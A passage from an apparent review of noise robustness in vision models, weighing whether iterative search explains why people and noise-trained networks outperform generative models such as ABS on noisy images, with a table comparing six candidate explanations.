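### Correcting a first guess

A feedforward network computes its answer once, whereas search starts with a guess, checks how well it accounts for the image, and improves it. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe how this can help even with a single still image. Explanations that exclude each other compete, and compatible ones strengthen each other, so clear parts of a contour can help identify fainter ones. Max pooling gives a convolutional network a limited form of this competition, but only once at each layer. George and colleagues add that noise can break an object into separate pieces and feedback can help join them again.

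Several results suggest that search helps when a model of clean images guides it. Extra search steps improved the iterative variational autoencoder without any change to its weights, and models that searched for latent variables mostly beat those that relied on an encoder. But in HCN's noise tests, a single forward pass was good enough, so search doesn't explain why HCN beat the convolutional network.

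Search also can't make up for a cause missing from the model. In the example with eleven pixels, the Gaussian model computes its answer exactly, without a search, and still answers B. ABS runs a long search for every digit and still fails on stripes, because none of its decoders can produce them. A better search might even increase the probability that such a model assigns to the wrong answer.

The human results also limit this explanation. People did far better than the networks on noisy pictures even when a brief display and a mask left them little time to search. Convolutional networks trained on noise need no search, since they label each picture in one forward pass.

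### Which explanations fit both sets of results?

| Explanation | Failures of generative models | Successes of noise-trained networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance on any predictive feature | Partly: a DBN's final training is discriminative, but ABS's isn't | Yes: noise makes fragile features less useful |
| Noise treated as texture | No: the failures occurred on digits, which have almost no texture | Partly: networks can gain robustness without relying more on shape |
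| Activations outside the trained range | Mostly: it covers DBNs and encoders, but not ABS | Yes: training covers the new range |
| No separation of shape and surface | Partly: the models that failed lack it, but so does HCN | No: these networks lack it too |
| No cause for noise | Yes | Yes, if training teaches an equivalent rule |
| No search | Partly: ABS searches and still fails | No: these networks don't search |

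The two explanations that best fit both sets of results are that the model doesn't include noise as a possible cause of pixel values, and that noise shifts a network's activations. They are compatible, because the first concerns how much a noisy pixel should count as evidence and the second concerns what happens inside a network that has never learned this. Training on noise can fix both problems.

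The evidence for shifted activations is more direct, because changing only the normalisation of networks that classify photographs raised their accuracy. The evidence for noise as a separate cause comes mainly from tests on digits and from comparisons between models that also differ in several other ways. However, it is the only one of the six explanations that accounts for why ABS can search carefully through all the images it can generate and still choose the wrong digit.
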